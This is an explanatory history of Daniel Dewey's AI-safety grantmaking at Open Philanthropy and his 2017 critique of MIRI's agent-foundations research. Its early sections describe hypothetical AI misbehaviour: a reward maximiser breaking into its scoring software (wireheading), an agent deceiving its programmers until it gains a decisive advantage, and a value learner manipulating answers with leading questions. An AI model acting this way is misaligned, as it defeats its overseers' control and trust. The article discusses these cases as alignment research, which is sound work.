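# Daniel Dewey at Open Philanthropy: early grants for AI safety and the assessment of MIRI's research

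## Dewey's path to Open Philanthropy, up to 2015

The researcher Daniel Dewey was the program officer for potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, from about 2015 to 2019. A program officer looks for possible grants in one area, investigates them and recommends the ones worth making. Before joining Open Philanthropy, Dewey was a fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which studied large-scale risks to humanity, and helped the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit, run a 2015 grant competition for AI safety research. In 2017 he published a sceptical assessment of the theoretical work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied how to make advanced AI safe.

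Open Philanthropy began as a joint project of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. It was tiny when Dewey first dealt with it. At the start of 2015, six people spent more than half their time on it, according to its head, Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*. The staff compared causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, then looked for a specialist to lead each cause they chose. Few philanthropists worked on AI safety in 2015, according to Berger and Oehlsen in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, so it did well on neglectedness.

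The post covered the risks of what Open Philanthropy called transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave a rough definition and a more detailed one. Roughly, transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. In the detailed version, any one of three things is enough:

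- AI that could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI that could do the jobs making up most full-time employment worldwide, or over half of world wages (as of 2016), unaided and at a cost similar to that of human workers.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI-centred technology advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

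None of this requires consciousness, or even human-level ability in every area. Karnofsky estimated the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He called that view moderately robust, and was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more.

In a talk, Dewey (2017) distinguished strategic risks, which come from how influential actors react to advanced AI, from misalignment risks, which concern whether AI systems will reliably do what people want. His own research had been about misalignment.

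### Learning what to value

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) starts from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system receives a numerical reward after its actions and learns to collect as much of it as it can. The paper argues that maximising expected reward is not a human goal. Designers send reward as a signal when they see something they like. A weak system can get it only by doing the task, but a very capable one may be able to take over whatever sends the signal.

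For example, suppose a customer awards a delivery drone one point per sandwich, and the drone can deliver ten a day. If it tries to break into the scoring software, it has a 5% chance of succeeding, after which it could award itself 1,000 points a day. (The drone comes from *Value learners & wireheading*, a short explainer of Dewey's proposal; the numbers are made up.) Delivering sandwiches earns 10 points a day and attempting the break-in earns at least 50 in expectation, so a reward maximiser tries the break-in. Researchers call this wireheading. Punishing the attempt doesn't obviously help. In MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that punishment would only give the agent a reason to deceive and placate its programmers until it had a decisive advantage.

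Dewey's alternative, the value learner, has no reward to seize. It starts out unsure which utility function is the right one, where a utility function is a rule that gives a score to a whole course of events. It treats what it observes as evidence about which function is right. At step $k$ it chooses the action

$$y_k=\arg\max_{y_k}\sum_{x_k\,yx_{k+1:m}} P_1(yx_{\le m}\mid yx_{<k}\,y_k)\sum_{U} P_2(U\mid yx_{\le m})\,U(yx_{\le m})$$

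Here $y$ stands for actions and $x$ for observations, $yx_{<k}$ is the history so far, and $yx_{\le m}$ is a complete history up to the final step $m$. $P_1$ is the probability that a given complete history occurs if the agent takes action $y_k$ now. $P_2$ is the probability that $U$ is the right utility function, given that history. For each action, the agent scores each possible future under every candidate utility function, weights each score by how likely that function would be given that future, and averages the results over all possible futures. A reward maximiser has the same outer sum but replaces the inner sum with the sum of the rewards.

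The drone doesn't know whether the customer wants the sandwich at home or at the office. Today is a holiday, so $P_2$ gives 80% to "home" and 20% to "office". Delivery to the right place scores 1 and to the wrong place 0, so flying home has an expected score of 0.8 and flying to the office 0.2. If the drone can phone first, it will learn where to go and score 0.95, losing 0.05 because the sandwich gets cold. It phones without having been programmed to ask, because $P_2$ takes the reply into account and asking therefore raises the expected score. The break-in scores 0 under both candidate functions, since no sandwich arrives.

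This is a real improvement, but it requires designers to supply an idea of what counts as evidence about the utility function, a major condition stated in the paper's abstract. All the difficulty of saying what people want is now in $P_2$, and a bad $P_2$ brings back something close to the original problem. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) worked out when agents that learn their values will steer that learning. Suppose the drone's deliveries to the office succeed only half the time. An honest phone call is now worth 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.85. A leading question that always gets the answer "home" is worth 0.95 if the answer is taken at face value in $P_2$, so the drone asks the leading question. Armstrong proposed an "indifferent" agent, which avoids the problem entirely.

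Bill Hibbard raised a different problem. Utility in Dewey's formula depends on the agent's history of actions and observations, and an agent can fool its own sensors. In Hibbard's reply, *Model-based Utility Functions*, the agent first infers a model of its environment and then computes utility from that model. The difficulty then becomes matching human goals with structures in a model nobody has seen yet. Dewey returned to reward in a 2014 paper on what he called reward engineering, which means setting up rewards so that a system that earns a lot of reward has also behaved well. He argued that this becomes both more important and harder as systems become more general and autonomous. This question is less ambitious than the one in the 2011 paper and closer to how people actually train AI.

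### Highly reliable agent design

Nobody could run Dewey's value learner, because its sums range over every possible future and every candidate utility function. Dewey was specifying an ideal, hoping that a clear one would help people judge later practical approximations. MIRI worked in the same way, and the part of its programme that Dewey later assessed is easiest to understand with his paper in mind.

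Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. (This is stricter than the operator-centred definition above, since operators can intend harm.) They divide the problem into three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, specifying beneficial goals (which includes value learning), and making sure the agent cooperates while its programmers fix their mistakes. The first challenge is highly reliable agent design, or HRAD, the search for a complete and principled description of how an AI system should reason and decide, leaving efficiency aside.

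Soares and Fallenstein argue in the agenda that even thorough testing is not enough. They cite an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have shown this. A system cleverer than its designers could find far stranger shortcuts, so Soares and Fallenstein want a formal account of why it should behave well outside the test. They use chess to illustrate how such an account could help. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search backwards through the tree of all possible games. No computer could build a tree that large, but the description gave programmers the concepts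 they needed to explain why a practical shortcut should work.

HRAD has four main topics:

- Epistemology, which the agenda calls realistic world-models. The standard ideal of learning from data, Solomonoff induction, puts the learner outside the world and lets it watch through a single channel. A real AI system is a physical part of the world it is trying to predict, and no comparable ideal exists for that case.
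- Decision theory, the study of what it means to choose well. The hard cases are ones where other parts of the world mirror the agent's choice, for example when an exact copy faces the same decision and will do whatever the agent does.
- Logical uncertainty, or how to hold sensible probabilities about facts that already follow from what one knows but would take too long to work out.
- Vingean reflection, or how an agent can justifiably trust a more capable agent, such as its own successor, without being able to simulate it. A chess player can be confident that a stronger program will win without being able to predict its moves.

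Logical uncertainty is the least familiar of these. One example is uncertainty about a digit of pi far beyond any that a computer has reached. The definition of pi fixes the digit, so ordinary probability theory requires a reasoner to give the true value probability 1 and the other nine probability 0. A reasoner with limited time can't work out which value is true, so it is sensible to give each one a probability of 1/10 and, on learning that the digit is even, to raise this to 1/5 for each of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. People already reason this way informally. The research problem is to find general rules that cover all of mathematics, including statements related in ways the reasoner hasn't noticed yet.

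### The 2015 grant competition

By January 2015 Dewey's work had turned from theory towards organising the field. He was then the Alexander Tamas Research Fellow on Machine Superintelligence and the Future of AI, according to a paper he wrote with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. The three drafted a document on research priorities for robust and beneficial AI. FLI released it with an open letter after a conference in Puerto Rico, and Elon Musk announced $10 million for research grants, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015).

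FLI planned to give out about $6 million of this in a first round, which Dewey was heavily involved in administering. It received nearly 300 proposals. On 1 July, *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) announced 37 winning teams and about $7 million in funding over three years. Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000 of that, roughly a sixth.

GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) gives Open Philanthropy's reasons for contributing. This was the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety, and Open Philanthropy wanted it to go well, partly because good researchers who were rejected might not return to the field. Howie Lempel, its program officer for global catastrophic risks, read the first-round proposals with help from Dario Amodei, a technical advisor, and they concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. The extra money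 also got around an accounting problem. Musk's gift had to be paid out at $2 million a year for three years, so any one- or two-year project would leave part of the later budgets unspent.

Among the winners, Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano led projects on learning human values, the problem Dewey had addressed in his 2011 paper. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI also received a grant, as did teams working on autonomous weapons, on the economics of AI and on systems that explain their decisions. Deep learning, which was already driving much of the progress in AI, received a fairly small share. GiveWell offered a tentative explanation. Reviewers had told finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong teams at leading institutions withdrew, perhaps because such a small grant wasn't worth the paperwork.

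GiveWell also acknowledged that FLI was both a partner, with reason to point out weak proposals, and a fundraiser, with reason to praise them. Open Philanthropy found clearly fewer very strong first-round proposals than FLI's poll of reviewers had led it to expect. GiveWell disclosed that Dewey, one of the main contacts for the grant, was a friend and former coworker of Nick Beckstead, who took part in the decision.

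The competition changed Open Philanthropy's view that the field was too thin to occupy anyone full-time. In *Open Philanthropy Project Update*, Karnofsky (2015) wrote on 17 September that interest and projects were growing fast enough that the area might need a specialist, and that a contractor who "could become a Program Officer" had begun a deeper investigation. He didn't name the contractor, but his review of the year, published in April 2016, said that Open Philanthropy had started working with Dewey on a trial basis in 2015 and now counted him among its three program officers for single causes, with AI risk as his full-time job for 2016. So the trial almost certainly began by mid-September 2015 and became a regular post by the following April. Dewey was the first to hold that post.

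In April 2017, a year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy reviewed the grant, relying mostly on Dewey's and Lempel's judgements. According to its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), about eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding bar before Open Philanthropy's money arrived. Six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. These results don't quite isolate the grant's effect, because without it FLI might have trimmed other budgets and funded some of the eight anyway.

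Dewey thought four of the 37 projects were especially likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them directly. It was less enthusiastic about six policy and strategy projects, which it probably wouldn't have funded itself, and about eight grants to people and groups in the effective altruism community, who would quite likely have done similar work anyway. Dewey had low confidence in these views because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth.

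The result is modest, and the evidence for it is thin. The verdict on the eight marginal projects was based on the grantees' own first-year reports. Dewey was judging a competition he had helped to run, and outsiders can't check the ratings because the review leaves most projects unnamed to protect reputations. Still, the review doesn't seem promotional. Lempel believed the benefits of taking part justified the money but was less sure they justified his time. The reviewers were surprised that many of the three-year projects had budgets averaging around $60,000 a year, since they would have expected a single graduate student to cost more.

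Open Philanthropy also became more worried about relabelling, where researchers describe work they would have done anyway as AI safety. FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended, but those counts don't show how much of the safety research was new. Judging that requires someone who knows the technical problems well enough to read the proposals closely, which was Dewey's job by then.

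## The grants of 2015 to 2019 and the reasons for them

### Two fields to build

In 2016 Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority, though it was committing staff time more than money. Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that senior staff time was the scarcer resource and that Open Philanthropy might not find any very large grants to make that year. His biggest doubt had long been about tractability, because transformative AI could plausibly be more than 100 years away and work done so early might be wasted. He changed his mind partly because he now saw a real chance of it arriving within 20 years, which made current technical work more likely to be relevant. Conversations about open technical problems had also convinced him that there was plenty to do.

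Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, set out the strategy that followed. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10%, based on conversations with AI researchers. He named a year because Open Philanthropy had said "20 years" in 2016 and he didn't want the date to move later each time someone repeated the forecast. The forecast affected which grants he favoured because Open Philanthropy increasingly thought it could make the most difference if transformative AI came soon. A major test of any project was therefore whether it would be useful if AI matched human abilities within about 20 years.

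Dewey argued for field building by comparing two worlds. In one, transformative AI arrives somewhat by surprise, and few people have spent their careers thinking about its long-term effects. In the other, professionals have worked on the problem for years and criticised each other's work. He thought a good outcome was much more likely in the second. Field building also gave Open Philanthropy something to measure, since nobody can test several interventions on the long-run course of civilisation and keep the one that worked. He acknowledged that growth of the field might be the wrong target, and the relabelling that worried Open Philanthropy after the 2015 competition makes that a serious possibility.

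Dewey wanted two fields, one for each kind of risk. Strategic risks arise because humanity may come to exert most of its influence over the world through AI, which gives governments and companies a reason to develop it first. He feared pre-emptive conflict, winners who use AI for their own benefit, and races in which spending on safety takes money away from winning. He hoped for professional strategists who could say what influential actors should do in many scenarios. They would need to understand geopolitics, the history of technology policy and enough machine learning to follow developers' forecasts.

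He knew of no academic discipline that combined these skills. "We're not really sure how to build this field," he said. Open Philanthropy was funding FHI, talking to think tanks, companies and government groups, and making a few experimental grants to see who would be productive.

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists 20 grants from 2015 to 2019 that had something to do with governance, and roughly estimates that only eight of them went almost entirely to that purpose. In 2020 alone there were 14 such grants. Even then, Open Philanthropy was still often unsure whether achieving a given goal, such as tighter regulation, would be good or bad in the long run. To show how much this matters, it gave the example of a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise no effect, which is worth 40 units in expectation. If the grant also has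 a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, so each unit costs twice as much.

Misalignment looked easier to Dewey as a field-building problem, because machine learning departments already contained people with the right skills. He had two research priorities:

- Reward learning, in which a system refines its understanding of people's goals by interacting with them, and acts cautiously when it is unsure and the stakes are high.
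- Reliability, which means making sure that a system trained on a narrow range of situations doesn't behave very differently in new ones.

The field lacked professors who could host students, students who wanted to work on these problems, and workshops where they could meet. These needs depended on one another, and money could help with all of them. Dewey argued that funding them made sense even if time was short, since PhD students already have many of the necessary skills and can start contributing soon.

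He also thought the downside was small. If alignment turned out to be easier than expected, the only result would be a field the world didn't quite need. Karnofsky had been more worried about the cause as a whole. He thought people could easily do harm while trying to do good, for instance by encouraging inaccurate media coverage that led to premature regulation.

### Professors and students

The first large academic grant went to Stuart Russell, who had written about research priorities with Dewey in 2015. On 29 August 2016, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced the grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch the centre at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy (2016) hoped the centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and would make the subject part of mainstream AI. Open Philanthropy's unfinished research into how philanthropists build fields suggested that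 successful efforts very commonly included new academic centres. It also knew of no mainstream academic of comparable seniority who was more focused on the risks of AI than Russell.

Open Philanthropy recorded a forecast with the grant, giving a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one relevant technical advisor. The grant averaged about $1.1 million a year, so the forecast depended partly on money from other funders.

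Open Philanthropy named no investigator for the launch grant. It named Dewey for two smaller, later grants, a $200,000 supplement for graduate students and postdocs and $705,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that hired machine learning researchers to work with the centre. It named Nick Beckstead for the eventual renewal, which was the largest of the four grants at $11,955,246.

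The next big academic grant, of $2.4 million over four years, went to Montreal. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) dates it to July 2017 and again names no grant investigator. Yoshua Bengio and his co-investigators received $1.6 million, and Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University received the rest. The institute already had plenty of money. Open Philanthropy gave each group the full amount its leaders thought they could use on safety research, which for Bengio was $400,000 a year.

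Bengio's students made the grant attractive to Open Philanthropy. Many of the most talented machine learning researchers passed through his lab before moving to other universities or to industry, so a change in the lab's interests could spread. Some technical advisors had reservations about parts of his research plan, but Open Philanthropy thought the grant worthwhile even if he followed that plan exactly.

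For other professors, Dewey began with planning grants, which paid for time to talk. He explained in his talk that Open Philanthropy's interests were a little unusual and hard to communicate, so it needed long conversations with professors and students to find projects that would suit both sides. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy gave a $25,000 planning grant for the computer scientist Percy Liang to take part in assessing a possible larger grant (*Stanford University — Percy Liang Planning Grant*). Liang received the larger grant, $1,337,600 over four years, in May (*Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, 2017). Both grant pages name Dewey as investigator.

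Open Philanthropy gave three reasons for the larger grant: training younger researchers, making technical progress and establishing the field. Liang planned to spend about a fifth of his research time on topics such as resistance to adversarial attacks and systems that can measure their own uncertainty. Two technical advisors reviewed the proposal and recommended funding it, though they disagreed with Liang, and with each other, about parts of it. Dewey had once doubted the usefulness of a line of research, and Liang persuaded him that it was likely to be useful. Open Philanthropy left the agenda open, and Dewey's change of mind is a fair argument for doing so.

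The PhD fellowship extended this approach. In May 2018, seven students out of more than 180 applicants received support worth about $1,245,000 over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018). Eight more, out of over 175 applicants, received about $2,325,000, according to its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019). Dewey was the investigator for both classes and for the 2021 class, which drew 397 applicants, so some of his grant work evidently continued after 2019.

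Fellows could decide for themselves which research would most improve the outcome of AI progress, and Open Philanthropy planned to bring them together once or twice a year. It wanted students who would make the long-term effects of AI a central focus, but it didn't require a safety project. Of the first seven fellows, Aditi Raghunathan worked on provably reliable machine learning, Felix Berkenkamp on robots that learn safely and Ruth Fong on explaining what neural networks represent internally. Noam Brown had built a champion poker program, and Chris Maddison worked on general tools for inference and optimisation. Dewey expected many of the best ideas to come from students with this freedom. But it's hard to tell afterwards what the money changed, since strong students would have written strong papers anyway.

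### OpenAI

The largest grant of the period went to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company. Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years in March 2017, more than twice the combined value of the launch grant to Russell's centre, the Montreal and Liang grants and the first two fellowship classes. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee its safety and governance work, and he planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy (2017) mentions a grant investigator but does not name them, so nothing published with the grant supports crediting it to Dewey.

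When OpenAI asked about funding for safety research, Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership, which it said mattered more to the case for the grant than what the money would pay for. It wanted to be close to one of the few organisations that were explicitly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would quite likely have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It considered plans for ten or more years ahead unreliable, so it preferred a position from which it could respond to events. It was also comfortable with the size of the grant because OpenAI had other large sources of revenue.

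When OpenAI launched, it stressed distributing AI widely, whereas Open Philanthropy thought it might prove important to keep some breakthroughs secret. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement with OpenAI, but it expected that some might arise.

This reasoning follows from the short-timelines test in Dewey's talk, and he said he was very excited about the partnership. But in its published case, Open Philanthropy doesn't discuss whether $30 million for a leading developer might speed up a development race, one of the strategic risks Dewey had listed.

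### The 2016 review of MIRI

Open Philanthropy had already reviewed a much smaller grant more elaborately and published a detailed account of the process. In 2016 it considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Beckstead was the primary investigator, and Dewey did much of the evaluation of MIRI's research agenda.

MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months, all on highly reliable agent design. Four dealt with logical uncertainty. The fifth, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff. Open Philanthropy wanted to know what an additional researcher might contribute, and to avoid older work that Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisors, might have helped with.

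Two of the four technical advisors (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each of the first four papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. The fifth result, on what MIRI called logical induction, was still confidential and existed only as a presentation, so Dewey and Christiano reviewed it themselves. The outside reviewers therefore did not see this result, which MIRI thought more impressive than its older work.

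Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda was supposed to make advanced AI safer, and talked with MIRI's staff many times. Finally he, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the advisors met for a day.

Their first conclusion was that MIRI had made fairly limited progress. Reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy judged the whole output to be roughly what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisors considered the lack of a supervisor important, because a supervised student would do substantially more.

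The second conclusion, which Open Philanthropy called particularly tentative, was that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. The advisors agreed strongly that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy cared most about this scenario, so even an advisor who liked the agenda in the abstract had a reason to rank it low.

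It turned down the larger grant and gave $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. It gave several reasons for giving anything at all:

- The assessment might be wrong. MIRI had worked on the problem for years when few others did, and hardly anyone was clearly qualified to judge it.
- MIRI added to the supply of safety researchers, and its unusual pessimism about standard methods added to the variety of their views.
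- The research might improve, especially since some staff had started on an agenda closer to machine learning.
- MIRI had written in depth about the value alignment problem as early as 2001, and the advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that this deserved support.
- Senior staff had given the review a great deal of time.

Apart from its reservations about the research, Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of alignment, and it worried about how little machine learning experience MIRI's staff had.

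Open Philanthropy could have justified giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the amount that best signalled its attitude. MIRI received more for the year than Liang (about $334,000) or Bengio's own group ($400,000) would, although those academic grants depended partly on how much safety work the professors could take on. Open Philanthropy thought it would probably renew MIRI's grant, and in October 2017 it made a much larger one, with Beckstead again as investigator.

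MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers would probably not be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for. Nate Soares, its executive director, gave an 8% chance that outside reviewers would think one of the logical uncertainty papers was good, and a 20% chance for another. If the lack of discussion explains the reviewers' lukewarm response, that response is weak evidence against the work. But a group doing mediocre research could make the same prediction and also be right. The forecast is therefore a reason to give the reviews less weight, but it is not evidence that MIRI's research was good.

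Soares agreed that the two papers were technically easy, and said that the proof in one had taken less than a week. He was impressed instead by an earlier step. A good reasoner about distant digits of pi should be able both to notice statistical patterns and to respect logical connections. MIRI's researchers had seen that the obvious method for acquiring either ability gets in the way of the other, and this helped lead them to logical induction. Reviewers asked to judge a finished paper could easily miss this earlier step.

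Dewey's disagreement is harder for MIRI to explain, because he had worked with its researchers before, knew alignment well from FHI and had spent those 100 hours. Soares expected most of the advisors' views to differ from MIRI's, but was surprised by how much Dewey's did. Soares blamed himself for much of the difference. Dewey had asked which specific failures would follow if programmers didn't understand logical uncertainty, and Soares tried to answer instead of explaining that MIRI didn't choose its problems that way. A summary Dewey wrote midway through the review showed that the two had misunderstood each other on many points, and Soares didn't address his questions properly until late in the review.

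So some of the 100 hours went on the wrong question. But if an informed and sympathetic reader can't find the case for a research programme after that much effort, the simplest explanation is that the case is weaker than its supporters believe.

### Did the advisors favour machine learning?

The most pointed objection to the process appeared in the comments on Dewey's *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). A commenter observed that all four technical advisors either had a machine learning background or favoured an approach to alignment based on it, and that Open Philanthropy didn't seem to have used advisors similarly inclined to be critical of OpenAI. Two of the four, Christiano and Amodei, worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had disclosed this, and also that both men shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

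Another commenter replied that Christiano had started out pursuing MIRI's approach, and that they could think of nobody outside MIRI who knew its work better. The first commenter then listed people from an online forum about agent foundations, three of whom had since joined MIRI. Open Philanthropy adds that Christiano, who had thought about the relevant topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisors about MIRI's work.

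This is a good answer to the charge that nobody on the panel understood MIRI, but a weaker defence of the panel's verdict. If the advisor who knew the subject best also liked the work best, the others' doubts may have come partly from unfamiliarity, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that Christiano's optimism might reflect a deeper understanding. But Christiano had himself tried MIRI's approach before moving towards machine learning, so his move is hard to attribute to ignorance of MIRI's approach.

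The objection applies more to the review's conclusion about the agenda's relevance to AI risk than to its conclusion about MIRI's progress. Open Philanthropy chose outside reviewers with expertise relevant to the papers to help judge progress. It relied on its own staff and the four advisors to judge relevance, so a shared preference for machine learning could have affected that judgment.

The complaint about the OpenAI grant is stronger. Adding MIRI's researchers to the panel would have done little to address it, because the grant was a bet on influence, not on a set of papers. People who doubted that a board seat could change a company's course would have been more useful critics. Open Philanthropy consulted other organisations, including safety-focused ones, but it published no reviews like those it had published of three MIRI papers. Even the commenter who defended the grant thought the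 public explanation reflected poorly on Open Philanthropy.

Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field. In December 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,111,000 for research at Berkeley led by Steinhardt, another of the four advisors. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* lists Dewey as the grant's investigator.

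## The 2017 assessment of MIRI's research, and the replies to it

After the 2016 review, Open Philanthropy said it hoped to write more about its reservations. Dewey did so in early July 2017, posting *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can. Colleagues, technical advisors and MIRI staff had already sent him objections to a draft. Instead of revising it further, he published a snapshot of his beliefs so that people outside this small circle could argue with him. He thought parts of it were very likely mistaken, but didn't know which.

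### The case for HRAD

Dewey had often come away from conversations with MIRI without a crisp reason for its confidence in HRAD. He and his colleagues tried writing down detailed arguments, but these persuaded few of them and didn't seem to capture what MIRI believed. He fell back on a simpler case, in wording that was his and Karnofsky's:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and with many plausible systems nobody will be able to intervene once they are capable enough.
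2. Designers who lack a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and decide don't know what they are doing, and will probably make lots of mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design of an advanced system are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.

If all three are true, designers should get the description first. To see how the second and third points work together, suppose, with made-up numbers, that a design involves 20 early decisions, each with a 5% chance of containing a mistake that matters. The chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If better theory cuts the risk per decision to 1%, the total falls to about 18%. The case appealed to Dewey because nobody has to know in advance which decision would have gone wrong. He compared HRAD to basic science, which has often made important discoveries that nobody could have predicted, as with Maxwell's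 and Turing's work.

He accepted much of this. He agreed that there may be a point after which nobody can intervene, that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that existing theories of ideal reasoning are unsatisfying in most or all of the ways MIRI thinks they are. He also agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced system unless they have some description of what it is doing that makes them confident it is aligned, but he doubted that HRAD would provide that description.

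In a comment, Soares called this a decent summary but changed the third point. He expected any large piece of software to contain plenty of trivial flaws, and he didn't think an AI system had to be bug-free or proven safe to be worth running. He worried about decisions that look small early on but later make a system extremely difficult to align. He compared them to the choice the designers of the C programming language made in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Decades later, this is still a major source of security holes.

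Soares also thought the most likely result of a serious flaw was that the system wouldn't work. If it did work, its developers might easily see that it was misaligned and have no idea how to fix it in a reasonable time. Dewey found this particularly helpful, and it makes MIRI's position more moderate than the three-step case suggests. On this account, HRAD would often help a careful team that is stuck, as well as one about to unknowingly cause a disaster.

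The two then ran into the misunderstanding that had taken up much of the 2016 review. Soares wrote that MIRI often focuses on kinds of failure that are easy to foresee. Dewey asked for examples, because he had thought that specific failures were the wrong way to understand HRAD. Soares gave several, including a system whose objective matches the intended one while the system is weak but diverges as the system grows more capable. He expected a better understanding of, say, reasoning about hypothetical choices to help with many failures at once, by making the first very capable systems easier to understand in general. He didn't claim that any one research problem would prevent a particular failure.

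This position is coherent but hard to check. If each topic helps only in a general way, an outsider can't look at a failure and tell whether progress on logical uncertainty would have prevented it.

### Has this kind of theory helped anyone build AI?

Dewey's first reservation was that HRAD probably won't apply to the advanced systems people build. He described its goal as a "complete axiomatic approach", meaning a set of axioms that fully describes some aspect of reasoning, chosen because the axioms or their consequences are desirable in themselves. He had found no case of anyone using such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or to design a system that avoided one.

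Dewey's main test case was AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent closely related to the reward maximiser he criticised in 2011. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations, halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, because the list of programs never ends. Dewey thought AIXI was very close to HRAD in spirit and saw no sign that it had been applicable to real systems. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him it was a useful source of inspiration, but he considered that a much weaker argument than MIRI's.

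He had other doubts about applicability:

- Researchers who had tried to describe modern machine learning in axiomatic terms had generally learned less from it than from other theory and from experiments.
- A practical system would need approximations of the ideal, and these might lose most of the properties that made the ideal attractive. He hadn't gathered evidence on this.
- The concepts might not match. In principle, a neural network learning to predict its inputs may be an approximation of ideal induction, yet that description could be useless for working out how the network might fail.

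Soares conceded that AIXI had limited influence. He thought this was because it combined ideas the field was already using, such as penalties for complexity and searching a tree of possible moves. He preferred the examples of Shannon, Turing, Bayes and Judea Pearl, who developed a formal treatment of cause and effect. Machine learning researchers use Bayesian arguments to justify their methods, and Soares expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way.

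These are better precedents than AIXI, but for something less ambitious. Bayes's theorem specifies how to revise a probability but leaves most of an AI system's design open. *Goalpost for usefulness of HRAD work*, a wiki page on the dispute, identifies this mismatch between critics, who ask whether complete axiomatic descriptions have been useful, and MIRI, which has in mind simple core ideas that would take a few paragraphs to explain. If MIRI needs only such core ideas, Dewey's search for precedents was too narrow. Soares's list also has a selection problem, since people remember Turing and forget the formal programmes that led nowhere. Dewey answered that he was thinking more about the point so that he could respond well, and the exchange stopped there.

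A commenter offered a more practical precedent from software in which several processes share data. Suppose an account holds $100, and two processes both read that balance. One adds $50 and writes $150, then the other subtracts $30 from the old balance and writes $70, when the result should be $120. Programmers can specify how such a system should behave using temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what will eventually or always happen. It doesn't help with the user interface or memory use, but it makes one difficult part of the job much easier. HRAD might do the same for part of an AI system. Dewey called the comparison interesting. This role seems too modest to support MIRI's view that catastrophe is very likely without HRAD, but it would be enough to make the research useful.

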